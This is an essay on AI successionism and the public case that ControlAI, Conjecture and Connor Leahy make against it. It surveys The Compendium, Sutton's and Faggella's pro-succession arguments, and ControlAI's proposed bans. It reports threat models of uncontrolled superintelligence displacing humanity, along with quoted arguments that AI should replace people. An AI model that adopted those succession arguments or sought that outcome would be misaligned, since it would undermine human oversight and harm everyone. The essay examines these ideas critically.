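# ControlAI, Conjecture and the public case against AI successionism

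## The two organisations and the people who say AI should replace humanity

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Its supporters, called successionists, include some AI researchers and technology entrepreneurs. Its opponents include Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI. *The Compendium* (2024), a long online essay about the dangers of AI by Leahy, Miotti and three co-authors, lists people who want AI to replace humanity as one of several groups racing to build AGI.

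Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole. Arguments for replacing humanity with AI usually concern superintelligence, because they depend on the AI being better than people in some way that matters.

### Conjecture and ControlAI

Leahy and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, in 2022. They had met at EleutherAI, an online community for open-source AI that Leahy had helped to found. Alfour came from theoretical computer science and had started a cryptocurrency consultancy in France. He became worried about catastrophic risk after using GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, according to the biography accompanying *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. In the interview,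 Alfour said he had feared runaway technological change even before he thought about AI, which he expects to speed up everything else. He said that ruin is the most likely outcome, but that people can do a lot to avoid it.

ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts legislation, lobbies politicians, seeks press coverage and makes videos. Its *About Us* page lists Miotti as founder and chief executive. The group operates in Britain and the United States, where it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby more freely than a charity. It began in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first campaign attacked "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies set out the precautions they would take as their models grew more powerful. ControlAI argues in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that these policies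 would have let the companies carry on without real limits, and claims credit for keeping them out of the summit's communiqué. A campaign against deepfakes followed, and since March 2025 ControlAI has campaigned on superintelligence.

The same few people have shaped both organisations. Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI, and Alfour advises ControlAI. Leahy was Conjecture's chief executive until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US Director. Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* introduces him in that role. It is reasonable to treat these people as one group, but what Leahy says in an interview is not necessarily ControlAI's position, especially if he said it while he was still running Conjecture.

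In its account of itself, ControlAI says that humanity risks extinction if people build a superintelligence they do not know how to control. This danger does not depend on anyone wanting humans gone.

### Four attitudes to replacement

Whether anybody does want humans gone is a separate matter, and the answer depends on what one counts as wanting it.

Some people want AI to replace humanity. They see keeping AI under permanent human control as a mistake, perhaps even a wrong done to the AI.

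Other people have no such goal but would accept replacement if the successor were good enough. Scott Alexander discusses some possible conditions in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*. One is consciousness, which in humans seems closely linked to brain waves that existing AIs lack. Another is individuality. Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly many distinct individuals, and is unsure whether many copies of one model would resemble a nation or a hive mind. A third is curiosity and art. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics because it helps with that goal, but it might have no use for music. Someone with conditions like these could consistently oppose most of the AI that companies are likely to build.

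A person can also knowingly risk extinction while hoping to avoid it. ControlAI accused the major AI labs of this in 2023, writing that the labs themselves put the chance of AGI wiping out humanity at 10–25%. Elon Musk, for example, runs his own AI company, xAI, but told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Even if the gamble seems indefensible, accepting a one-in-five risk of a disaster does not mean finding the disaster acceptable, so it does not by itself make someone a successionist.

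Finally, some people want AI to remain a tool. At a meeting in New York, Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told an audience that mostly disagreed with him, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026).

Successionism includes both wanting AI to replace humanity and being willing to accept it. Two other views are easily confused with it. The first is "handoverism", which *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI that would then decide our species' future. Humans could live on under its control, perhaps very comfortably. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected this to happen and was resigned to it, calling it "not my preferred outcome" but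 better than everyone dying. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Even if that is right, it does not measure how many people want AI to replace humanity.

The other is the hope that humans will turn themselves into something else, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want "posthumans" to supersede our biological species, and that the newer term "successionism" obscures them. Torres has a point, since *Homo sapiens* could disappear either way. But a person who hopes to be uploaded expects to be there afterwards, which is different from being content for AI to carry on without us.

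### Who holds the view

The best-known case also has the weakest evidence. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is supposed to have called Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for caring more about humans than about digital minds. Musk has told the story many times, including under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk testified that he called this insane, and that Page then called him a speciesist.

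The public knows Page's view only through other people's accounts, mainly Musk's. Musk was a plaintiff seeking more than $150 billion, and the story served his case that he had helped to found OpenAI out of concern for humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told", so he did not invent it for the trial. If the account is accurate, Page accepted replacement as long as some AI survived. It does not establish that he wanted humans to die out or was working towards it. Roytburg adds that, by Musk's own account, Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia.

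Musk's own position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. That is a natural reading of the metaphor, but the post is weak evidence for a settled view because it is one sentence long and leaves open what becomes of the bootloader.

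Richard Sutton is a much better documented case. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 he argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
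2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

This is a forecast, and a person can believe it and still dread it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said he agreed with all four steps, then spent the rest of the conversation pressing for a way to make the outcome good for people. Sutton also described the universe passing from an age of replicators, such as plants and humans, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed beings that can design others. He is a successionist because he said humans should be proud of bringing this about. It seemed to him that people could choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them.

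Patel objected that kinship is not enough reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too and people would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over events and that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of his argument, which says that people who refuse the change will lose power to more intelligent beings anyway.

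Sutton has been blunter elsewhere. In a 2023 talk he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave at the University of California, Los Angeles (Sutton, 2026), he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" as the universe's next big step. These statements go beyond conditional acceptance, since he welcomes succession and urges others to do the same. He has also founded an AI company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two discuss it in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

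Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Accelerationists hold that technology is good in itself and that people should build it as fast as possible. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". That amounts to indifference about whether future intelligent beings are human. He accepts replacement without any visible test of whether the successor deserves to replace humanity.

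Being friendly to e/acc does not show that a person holds the same view. Vox notes that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", that Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's remark is a boast about speed. Andreessen and Tan showed sympathy with the movement, but a person can sympathise with its hostility to regulation without having considered its views on biology.

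The clearest evidence of successionists as a group comes from the meetings that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises on what he calls a "worthy successor". In June 2025, WIRED reported on one held at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. In the excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Faggella says that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". According to his invitation, the event was not about AGI that "eternally serves as a tool". Faggella thus wants AI to replace humanity, provided that the successor is worthy, and he makes producing such a successor the purpose of the work.

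The invitation-only meeting where Carson spoke was held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox and published her account in May 2026. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy, applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in a sense live on.

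He explicitly accepted extinction, and he worked at the kind of company that might cause it. But Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell who he is or how much say he has over what his employer builds. Attendance alone proves little, as Carson's presence shows. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve humans and keep some version of them going, and a biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. Vox concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view". The meeting shows that the view has reached the major labs, but not how common it is there, because the audience was invited.

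Even a small group of people who hold this view may matter. Qureshi, summarising an interview with an observer of Silicon Valley culture, gives a reason: very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs have unusual influence. How much influence depends on whether the believers make the decisions. Among the people described here, Sutton has both stated the view openly and founded a company to build AI.

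## What The Compendium says about the people racing to build AGI

*The Compendium* describes successionists as playing only a small part in the race to build AGI. Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi wrote the essay for readers who know nothing about AI, and they call it a "living document" that they will revise as they change their minds.

Leahy explained the origins of *The Compendium* to Gus Docker in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a November podcast interview. The idea was his, though he said he had probably not contributed the most. He wanted to collect arguments scattered across blog posts and interviews and remove the jargon. He also thought nobody had described the politics of the field clearly, because many people who write about AI risk have ties to organisations they would need to criticise.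 Leahy said he could criticise anyone because his money did not depend on them, though he was running an AI company at the time.

### The argument in order

The Compendium starts from the claim that companies make progress in AI mainly by spending more on chips, data and staff, and much less by working out what intelligence is. It concludes that money decides who leads. It says that well-funded people with ideological motives started a race between companies, that Big Tech now backs those companies, and that nation states, in the words of its front page, "are getting roped in too".

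*Timeline of the AGI Movement*, a 2026 history written for the Buddhism and AI Initiative, gives dates for this sequence. In the 1990s a few enthusiasts on internet mailing lists began to take science-fiction ideas about superhuman machines literally. One of them, Shane Legg, co-founded DeepMind, the first company set up to build general-purpose AI, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. By 2023 training a leading model cost billions of dollars, so the smaller companies needed rich partners. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January of that year, and in September Anthropic made a deal worth up to $4 billion with Amazon's cloud business.

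This history relies partly on *The Compendium*, one of its three main sources. But another source is a paper that describes AGI as largely a fantasy that serves capitalist ends. So people who disagree about whether AGI is possible can still agree that the believers came before the big money.

The part about governments is less settled. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a race to AGI was under way, though it cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan's opening sentence is about "global dominance in artificial intelligence", which a government could pursue by selling chips and software without trying to build AGI.

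Finally, The Compendium argues that nobody could control what the winner builds. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research, and Leahy and his co-authors expect it to improve itself quickly to superintelligence and beyond. They think controlling such a system would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there is not enough time.

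Leahy attributes the difficulty to the fact that developers grow AI instead of writing it. He compared it with the Oracle database. A former employee had written online that the database had some 20 million lines of tangled code, and that a small change meant running millions of tests for days and then fixing the thousands of failures. Ordinary software in that state stops improving because its makers can no longer manage the complexity. A neural network keeps getting more capable as developers add data and chips, even though they have no code to inspect and can only test how it behaves. In Leahy's view, this removes a natural brake. Docker pointed out that OpenAI had sold a chatbot for years without a disaster. Leahy answered that scams and fake content were already doing serious harm, but he accepted that current systems still lacked some abilities that would make them as dangerous as AGI.

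### Five groups

Docker also asked whether AGI companies really resemble tobacco and oil companies, which mainly want to make money. Leahy agreed that they do not. He said the early race made little economic sense and had a deeply ideological, "even religious", side. One chapter of *The Compendium* sorts the people trying to build AGI into five groups by motive, though Leahy warned that the groups overlap. The descriptions here come from his explanation of the chapter in the interview, not from its text.

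The utopists believe that AGI could bring about a wonderful future and that they must build it first because they are the good guys. Leahy's examples are Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, many people at OpenAI, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The utopists drove the race in its early years, and Leahy called them the biggest problem because a good enough utopia can seem to justify anything that brings it closer. His example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist.

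Big Tech wants power, whether or not its executives believe in utopia. These companies now supply most of the resources, and each has paired with a smaller one: Google with DeepMind, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Leahy said the combination of Big Tech and the utopists mainly drives progress, with Big Tech taking over. Docker wondered if that might be good news, since a company interested in profit might be content to sell useful chatbots. Leahy thought it would be good news if AGI were far away, because profit-seeking companies are predictable and governments know how to regulate them. But he said that if AGI is close and the utopists have convinced Big Tech of it, "you're in really, really big trouble".

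Leahy describes the accelerationists as people who regard any opposition to new technology as bad. He named nobody, but Marc Andreessen is an obvious candidate. According to *My cover story in Jacobin*, Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

The zealots want AI to replace humanity, either because they consider AI a superior species or because they think humanity is evil and deserves to die. Leahy named Larry Page, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for early work on neural networks. The first motive fits Page, who, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution". The second is harder to find in Page's or Sutton's known statements, and Leahy gave no reason for including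 Schmidhuber. Leahy also told the story of Page calling Musk a speciesist as fact, although it rests mainly on Musk's word.

Leahy twice said that this camp is relatively small. He describes it for about a minute, part of which is a joke about people on Twitter. The summary published with *The Compendium* does not mention people who want AI to replace humanity. Others find the attitude more common. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier describes hearing at AI researchers' dinners and parties that people should "get out of the way" of AI. Party talk is poor evidence of what people would do, but it suggests that the outlook extends well beyond three famous men.

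The opportunists follow money and power. Leahy said they had been in blockchain before and have no loyalty to AGI. He did not estimate how much they or the accelerationists contribute to the race.

### The belief that drives the race

In their summary, Leahy and his co-authors call on humanity to oppose an "ideology", by which they mean the belief that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the main task of our time. They don't mean successionism, though a reader who has just read about the zealots could easily think so.

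*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) describes the first half of this belief in more detail, as the "dominance doctrine". Its four authors, Amadori, Behrens, Miotti and Alfour, all work for ControlAI or Conjecture. Supporters of the doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. The leader could then use superintelligence to develop new weapons and defences, disable its opponents easily and stay on top for good. The doctrine assumes that the people who build the superintelligence stay in control of it.

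A successionist doesn't need that assumption and might even be disappointed if it turned out to be true. Someone racing for power wants AGI to serve its builder, while a successionist wants AI to inherit the world and stop serving anyone. One person could hold both beliefs at different stages, for instance by wanting to be the one who creates humanity's successor, but neither belief implies the other. Leahy and his co-authors agree with the racers that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but they deny that the power would belong to its makers. Leahy told Docker that "the only winner is AGI."

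One of the three categories in the 2026 paper, the "replacement doctrine", could also cause confusion. It is the view that AI will take over many human jobs without overturning the economic and political order, not that AI will replace the human species. The paper classifies people by what they expect rather than what they want, and it has no category for successionism. Sutton, who expects power to pass to AI, makes much the same forecast as people who dread losing control, but he welcomes it.

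The argument that AGI could cause extinction does not depend on anyone welcoming extinction. Leahy and his co-authors compare superintelligence to humanity, which has wiped out many other species, usually without meaning to. They say AI systems would threaten us "not because they are malicious" but because we could not control them as they reshaped the world, "indifferent to our fate". Amadori and colleagues give the example of an AI with a harmless-sounding goal. Because almost any goal requires energy and materials, the AI might cover the planet with data centres and leave nothing for people.

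Companies can build such a system without anybody wanting extinction. Leahy thinks most bad things result from systems and incentives, and that deliberately evil people are a small minority. Each company has reasons to race, and if one refuses, another that cares less about the danger takes its place. The same selection happens among employees, since the people most worried about AGI tend not to take jobs building it. Leahy compared asking an AGI company's staff about the danger to asking the head of an oil company about climate change.

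These incentives would remain even if every successionist changed their mind. Successionists might still have a small effect. They have less reason than anyone to stop when warned that humans could die out, so a race that filters out worried people should favour them. This follows from Leahy's reasoning about selection, but he did not draw the conclusion himself, and his main argument does not depend on it.

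Incentives alone can't easily explain the race if AGI is certain to kill everyone. Leahy insisted that the race between America and China is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He said that if China builds AGI, everyone dies, and if America races too, everyone dies slightly sooner, so America gains nothing. But if the leaders of both countries believed this, they would have much less reason to race. They must therefore believe that they have a fair chance of controlling AGI, or care more about short-term rewards. Leahy attacked the first belief in the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argues at length that AGI is coming soon. Leahy complained that Aschenbrenner never shows that anyone will solve the problem of controlling it, and simply trusts that we will muddle through.

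### People who are hard to place

Amodei is building AI even though he fears it. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the risks of powerful AI, and Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, as 10–25%. Classing him as a utopist works well enough, because fear can be a reason to race for someone who trusts himself more than his rivals. The 2026 paper classifies him less neatly. It uses his and Sam Altman's optimistic essays as examples of the "replacement doctrine", but also quotes his estimate in its discussion of extinction. It acknowledges that many experts do not fit a single category.

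Leahy was harsher about people in Amodei's position. He said that someone who truly feared extinction would leave a company like Anthropic, and that a worried chief executive should be begging the president to stop everyone at once. The first claim is too strong, because a person may stay in the sincere but possibly mistaken belief that the company would be more reckless without them. The second is a fairer test of sincerity, and Docker pointed out that some company leaders had gone to the government. Leahy replied with a story about a Senate hearing where a senator quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI was a grave threat to humanity's survival, and assumed he had meant jobs. By Leahy's account, Altman did not correct him.

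Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, is harder to classify because he does not mind whether future intelligent beings are human. He is probably not a zealot under Leahy's definition, since zealots think replacing humans is good and Verdon merely does not object to it. Accepting replacement still makes him a successionist, so counting only zealots would leave out some successionists.

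Leahy counts Page as a zealot, but Page also co-founded Google, one of the Big Tech companies that Leahy says want power. Page fits both groups, so Leahy's categories don't show which motive mattered when Google bought DeepMind.

Page may also have affected the race in a way that the five groups do not capture. According to *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he had lost his stake in DeepMind when Google bought it, and he became even more wary of Google after his quarrel with Page. If so, Page's apparent successionism helped to start a rival AGI company by alarming Musk. This again depends heavily on Musk's account of his own motives, but it suggests how a small group could have a large effect without building anything.

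### Driving a wedge

One of Leahy's aims in writing *The Compendium* was to "drive a wedge" between people who wrongly think they are allies. He told Docker that he often meets policymakers in Washington who are confused because people from the AI safety movement tell them AI could kill everyone, but say no when asked whether to ban it.

Leahy attributed this to a split in the movement between people who want to stop AGI from being built and people who want to build it, or think building it is acceptable so long as the right people are in charge. He placed Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism around the second position, though he said some people in those circles do want to stop AGI. He argued that any plan the two sides make together will end in confusion or betrayal as long as they believe they agree. He wanted both sides to state their views openly and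 have the argument, and said it might still end peacefully.

He himself thinks no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future. Asked if anybody ever should, he said the decision was not his and that humanity should make it democratically. He called it close to evil for one person to impose a future on everyone else by building AGI first. That objection would apply to successionists as much as to utopists.

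Leahy was angriest about the strategy its supporters call "entente", which holds that America and its allies should reach AGI before China. He said that Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and parts of the research organisation RAND were promoting it, and accused them of deceiving the US government to get the AGI they wanted. He compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Critics of that plan warned that the Soviet Union might attack before the shield was ready, and Carl Sagan argued that even a successful nuclear strike would cause a nuclear winter that harmed the attacker too.

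The comparison explains why Leahy thinks the strategy is dangerous, but it is not evidence that anyone is lying. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Altman and Amodei have both argued publicly that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first. They may well believe this. Two years later, Miotti, Alfour and their colleagues described much the same view as a sincere but uncertain bet.

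Leahy's targets were the companies and funders who share his fear of AGI but help to build it anyway. A wedge would be of little use against successionists. Sutton, for example, is so open about his view that hardly anyone trying to prevent extinction is likely to mistake him for an ally.

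## How ControlAI and Connor Leahy raise the subject in public

ControlAI rarely mentions people who want AI to replace humanity, and never does so in its requests to politicians. Leahy talks about them more, usually because an interviewer has brought them up.

### ControlAI's posts and publications

On 10 November 2025, ControlAI posted on Bluesky that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, saw many signs that people want superintelligence "to replace or threaten our species". The post named none of these people and did not ask readers to do anything. It is also ambiguous, because someone can build an AI that threatens humanity without wanting it to replace it. Suleyman is well placed to hear what people in the industry say, but he also competes with many of them.

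ControlAI published 24 different posts between 31 October and 13 November, and only this one was about people wanting AI to replace humanity. Two others also quoted Suleyman, but about the danger of AIs that improve themselves or set their own goals, which he said nobody should build. Most of the rest announced new supporters in Parliament or relayed warnings about losing control of AI.

Five days before the Suleyman post, ControlAI quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, as saying that countries would work together to stop AI from taking over "'cause nobody wants that". Hinton was talking about governments, so he and Suleyman could both be right. Still, a group trying to alarm the public about successionists would probably not have shared Hinton's remark. Two weeks on one platform is a small sample, but ControlAI's other material is similar.

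ControlAI's home page says that companies are racing to build superintelligence, that nobody has a way to control it, and that success could mean human extinction. It does not mention anyone who would welcome that extinction. One issue of ControlAI's newsletter, by Tolga Bilge and Miotti, reported a poll on superintelligence under the line "Artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse." A successionist would disagree with that line, but so might someone who expects a wise AI to govern living humans.

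Miotti's public statements are mostly about losing control of AI. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, a 2026 article for the Spectator, he warns that AI systems "themselves are threats, not just humans", and gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own. The topics listed for his March 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, published by Nonzero (2026), include the comparison with nuclear weapons, an inspection regime and the warning signs of superintelligence. In *The War Against AI Has Begun*, McCormack introduces another interview with Miotti by describing how AI tools "quietly cross from assistance into replacement", a gradual process that could happen even if everyone involved disliked the result.

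### Leahy's interviews

Leahy also usually argues from the difficulty of control. The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025) opens with him asking who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources. The host, Nate Hagens, suggested that things might go well if the AI were wiser and kinder than people. Leahy agreed this was possible but said nobody knows how to make a computer wise and hardly anyone is really trying. His answer is also an argument against hoping for a worthy successor, though he was not discussing that idea.

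In March 2025, Leahy and Alfour discussed *The Compendium* on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the programme's contents list, the section on "Competing AI Development Ideologies" lasted just under three minutes in an interview of well over an hour. The works listed for that section are Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and Andreessen's manifesto, so it seems to have dealt mainly with utopists and accelerationists.

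The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025) would have been a natural place for Leahy to attack successionists. The episode explains that today's accelerationists and many of their fiercest opponents descend from the same group, the Extropians. The group began in the 1980s and hoped that technology would overcome death and other human limits. Max More, one of its founders, recalled wanting to integrate with AI and become "something posthuman". Leahy said he had been an accelerationist between about 16 and 19, and compared it to his emo phase. He changed his mind after reading a blog post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, argued that something very smart would probably be hard to control.

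Leahy expected people to hand power to AI willingly, but for ordinary reasons. Companies and politicians would rely on it to beat their rivals, until one day humans were no longer in charge. He did not accuse the other side of wanting humans gone. He proposed making it illegal even to attempt to build superintelligence, as it is illegal to make explosives in your backyard.

Leahy came closest to blaming successionists for the AI race in *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German-language interview with Everlast AI. A transcript site dates it October 2025, but Leahy discusses his job at ControlAI and the US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, so he must have given it in 2026. The interviewer pointed out that Amodei had taken the title *Machines of Loving Grace* from a 1967 poem in which people return to nature while machines watch over them, and asked whether the companies might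 want humanity to end up in a zoo like that.

Leahy answered that people who say such things are either nihilists, who want money and do not care whether AI wipes us out, or transhumanists, who "want humans to be replaced or improved". He said he had eaten dinner with Amodei and talked to Sam Altman many times, and that many people at their companies are transhumanists. He said the belief is like a religion and has a lot of power in Silicon Valley.

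This sounds much more serious than Leahy's November 2024 description of a relatively small camp of zealots. But "replaced or improved" also covers people who hope to transform themselves and live on. Leahy acknowledged this ambiguity, saying that whether "we" or "they" would be the next thing depends on how you see it. He also declined to say which individuals belonged in which category. The interview therefore does not show that he now thinks successionists dominate the AI companies, though a casual viewer could easily get that impression. The channel made that more likely by putting the remark about replacement in the video's opening minute.

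Leahy also said that a friend, whom he called one of the best researchers in AI safety, had dropped his project because he now believed that Anthropic's Claude has true goodness in it and could safely run the world. Leahy called this a case of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot distort a person's judgement. He did not name the friend, so nobody else can check the diagnosis. The friend wanted to hand control to AI, which need not involve replacing humans.

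The interview also touched on Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Leahy had named as a zealot in 2024. Schmidhuber had argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to wipe us out, just as people do not kill ants out of malice. Leahy replied that people do kill ants when they want to build a car park. A few minutes later, while comparing the AI industry's lobbying to the tobacco industry's, he called arguing about Schmidhuber's opinion a "distraction" and said the same of Amodei's essays. He said it would be better to ask Amodei whether he is building something that could wipe out all humans and, if so, to tell him to stop.

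If that is the right question, Leahy's case does not depend on his account of the transhumanists and nihilists, because he wants everyone to stop, whatever they believe.

Leahy discussed successionism most directly on the Modern CTO podcast. Judging by the events he mentions in both, he recorded it within weeks of the Everlast interview. The host, Joel Beasley, asked what he thought of the idea that humans are a "biological bootloader" for something more advanced. Leahy said he had got into more than one fight about the idea and called it "extremely sociopathic". He compared it to something said by Thanos, the Marvel villain who sets out to kill half of all living things. He said it means that all your children should die because machines will bring about a greater good. Beasley was surprised that anybody proposed this, and Leahy explained that a bootloader gets ejected once it has done its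 job.

Beasley preferred the image of a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, and Leahy's tone changed. He raised the deeper question of what we would endorse as our successors. People are happy for their children to inherit the world, but he thinks nobody knows whether they should ever feel the same about something that isn't human, and he considers this among the hardest questions in philosophy. He did not rule it out, but he objected that companies cannot even stop ChatGPT from encouraging children to kill themselves, so they are in no position to design a successor that humanity would endorse. He also asked who gets to decide whether to replace humans, and complained that at present it is whoever does it first.

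These replies are stronger than the comparison with Thanos because someone who wants a worthy successor could accept them. They have good reason to worry about a company that cannot control what it makes.

Leahy named only one thinker in this part of the interview, Nick Land, a philosopher whose work he called vile and advised people not to read. Some Marxists had wanted to speed capitalism up so that it would collapse sooner. By Leahy's account, Land asked what would happen if it never collapsed, and capital went on displacing labour until it needed no people. The idea makes little sense if capital means factories, but more if it means AI that can work and reproduce itself. Leahy rejects what Land stands for but finds him useful as a forecaster. He told Everlast AI that superintelligence would be "ultimate capital", able to build more capital without humans.

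### Talking to the other side

Leahy has also debated people from the other side in person. Before *The Compendium* came out, he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. They talked more about competition, entropy and the danger of too much legislation than about whether AI should replace people. He also debated the programmer George Hotz, who favours building AI quickly and giving everybody access to it. Hotz is an accelerationist of a sort, but he feared that a small group would have superintelligence when he did not, which is different from wanting humans to disappear.

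Dan Faggella, who organises the "worthy successor" meetings, has interviewed both Leahy and Miotti on his podcast, The Trajectory. Miotti's interview, *A Human-First AI Future*, was released on 27 December 2024, and Leahy's, *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, two weeks later. Miotti's title contrasts sharply with the programme's declared interest in "what's after man", but both interviews belong to a series on governance. The notes to Leahy's interview list the four questions of the series: how important it is to govern AGI, what governance should try to do, what it might look like, and what innovators and regulators should do now.

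A successionist can have practical reasons to care about those questions. Faggella wants a successor that deserves to take over, and a reckless race might produce an unworthy one. So he could support some of the same restrictions as ControlAI for a time, even though he and Miotti want very different futures.

### What ControlAI asks for

ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to draft policies, explain the danger to everyone involved in making laws, and ask each of them to take a public position. In Britain, ControlAI asks members of parliament and of the devolved legislatures to sign a three-paragraph statement, which lgonza and a co-author reproduce in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI but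 warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

The British statement does not mention successionists or ask for a ban on superintelligence, so a politician could sign it without supporting one. The group itself wants a ban, according to *Andrea Miotti*, a ControlAI page for journalists.

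ControlAI also helped draft an amendment to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled the amendment in March 2026. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. By early May the House of Commons had not considered it.

Leahy told Modern CTO that ControlAI was drafting a US bill to make it a crime to attempt to build superintelligence, as it already is to attempt to build a nuclear bomb. The bill would also regulate steps towards superintelligence, such as AI systems that develop better AI systems without human help. ControlAI took its definition of superintelligence from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy summarised the definition as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government.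 He also wants countries to check that other countries are not building superintelligence.

None of these requests mentions successionism, and there is little reason to include it. A ban would apply equally to a company trying to cure every disease and to one trying to create humanity's successor. Prosecutors would need to show what the company tried to build, and its motives would matter little.

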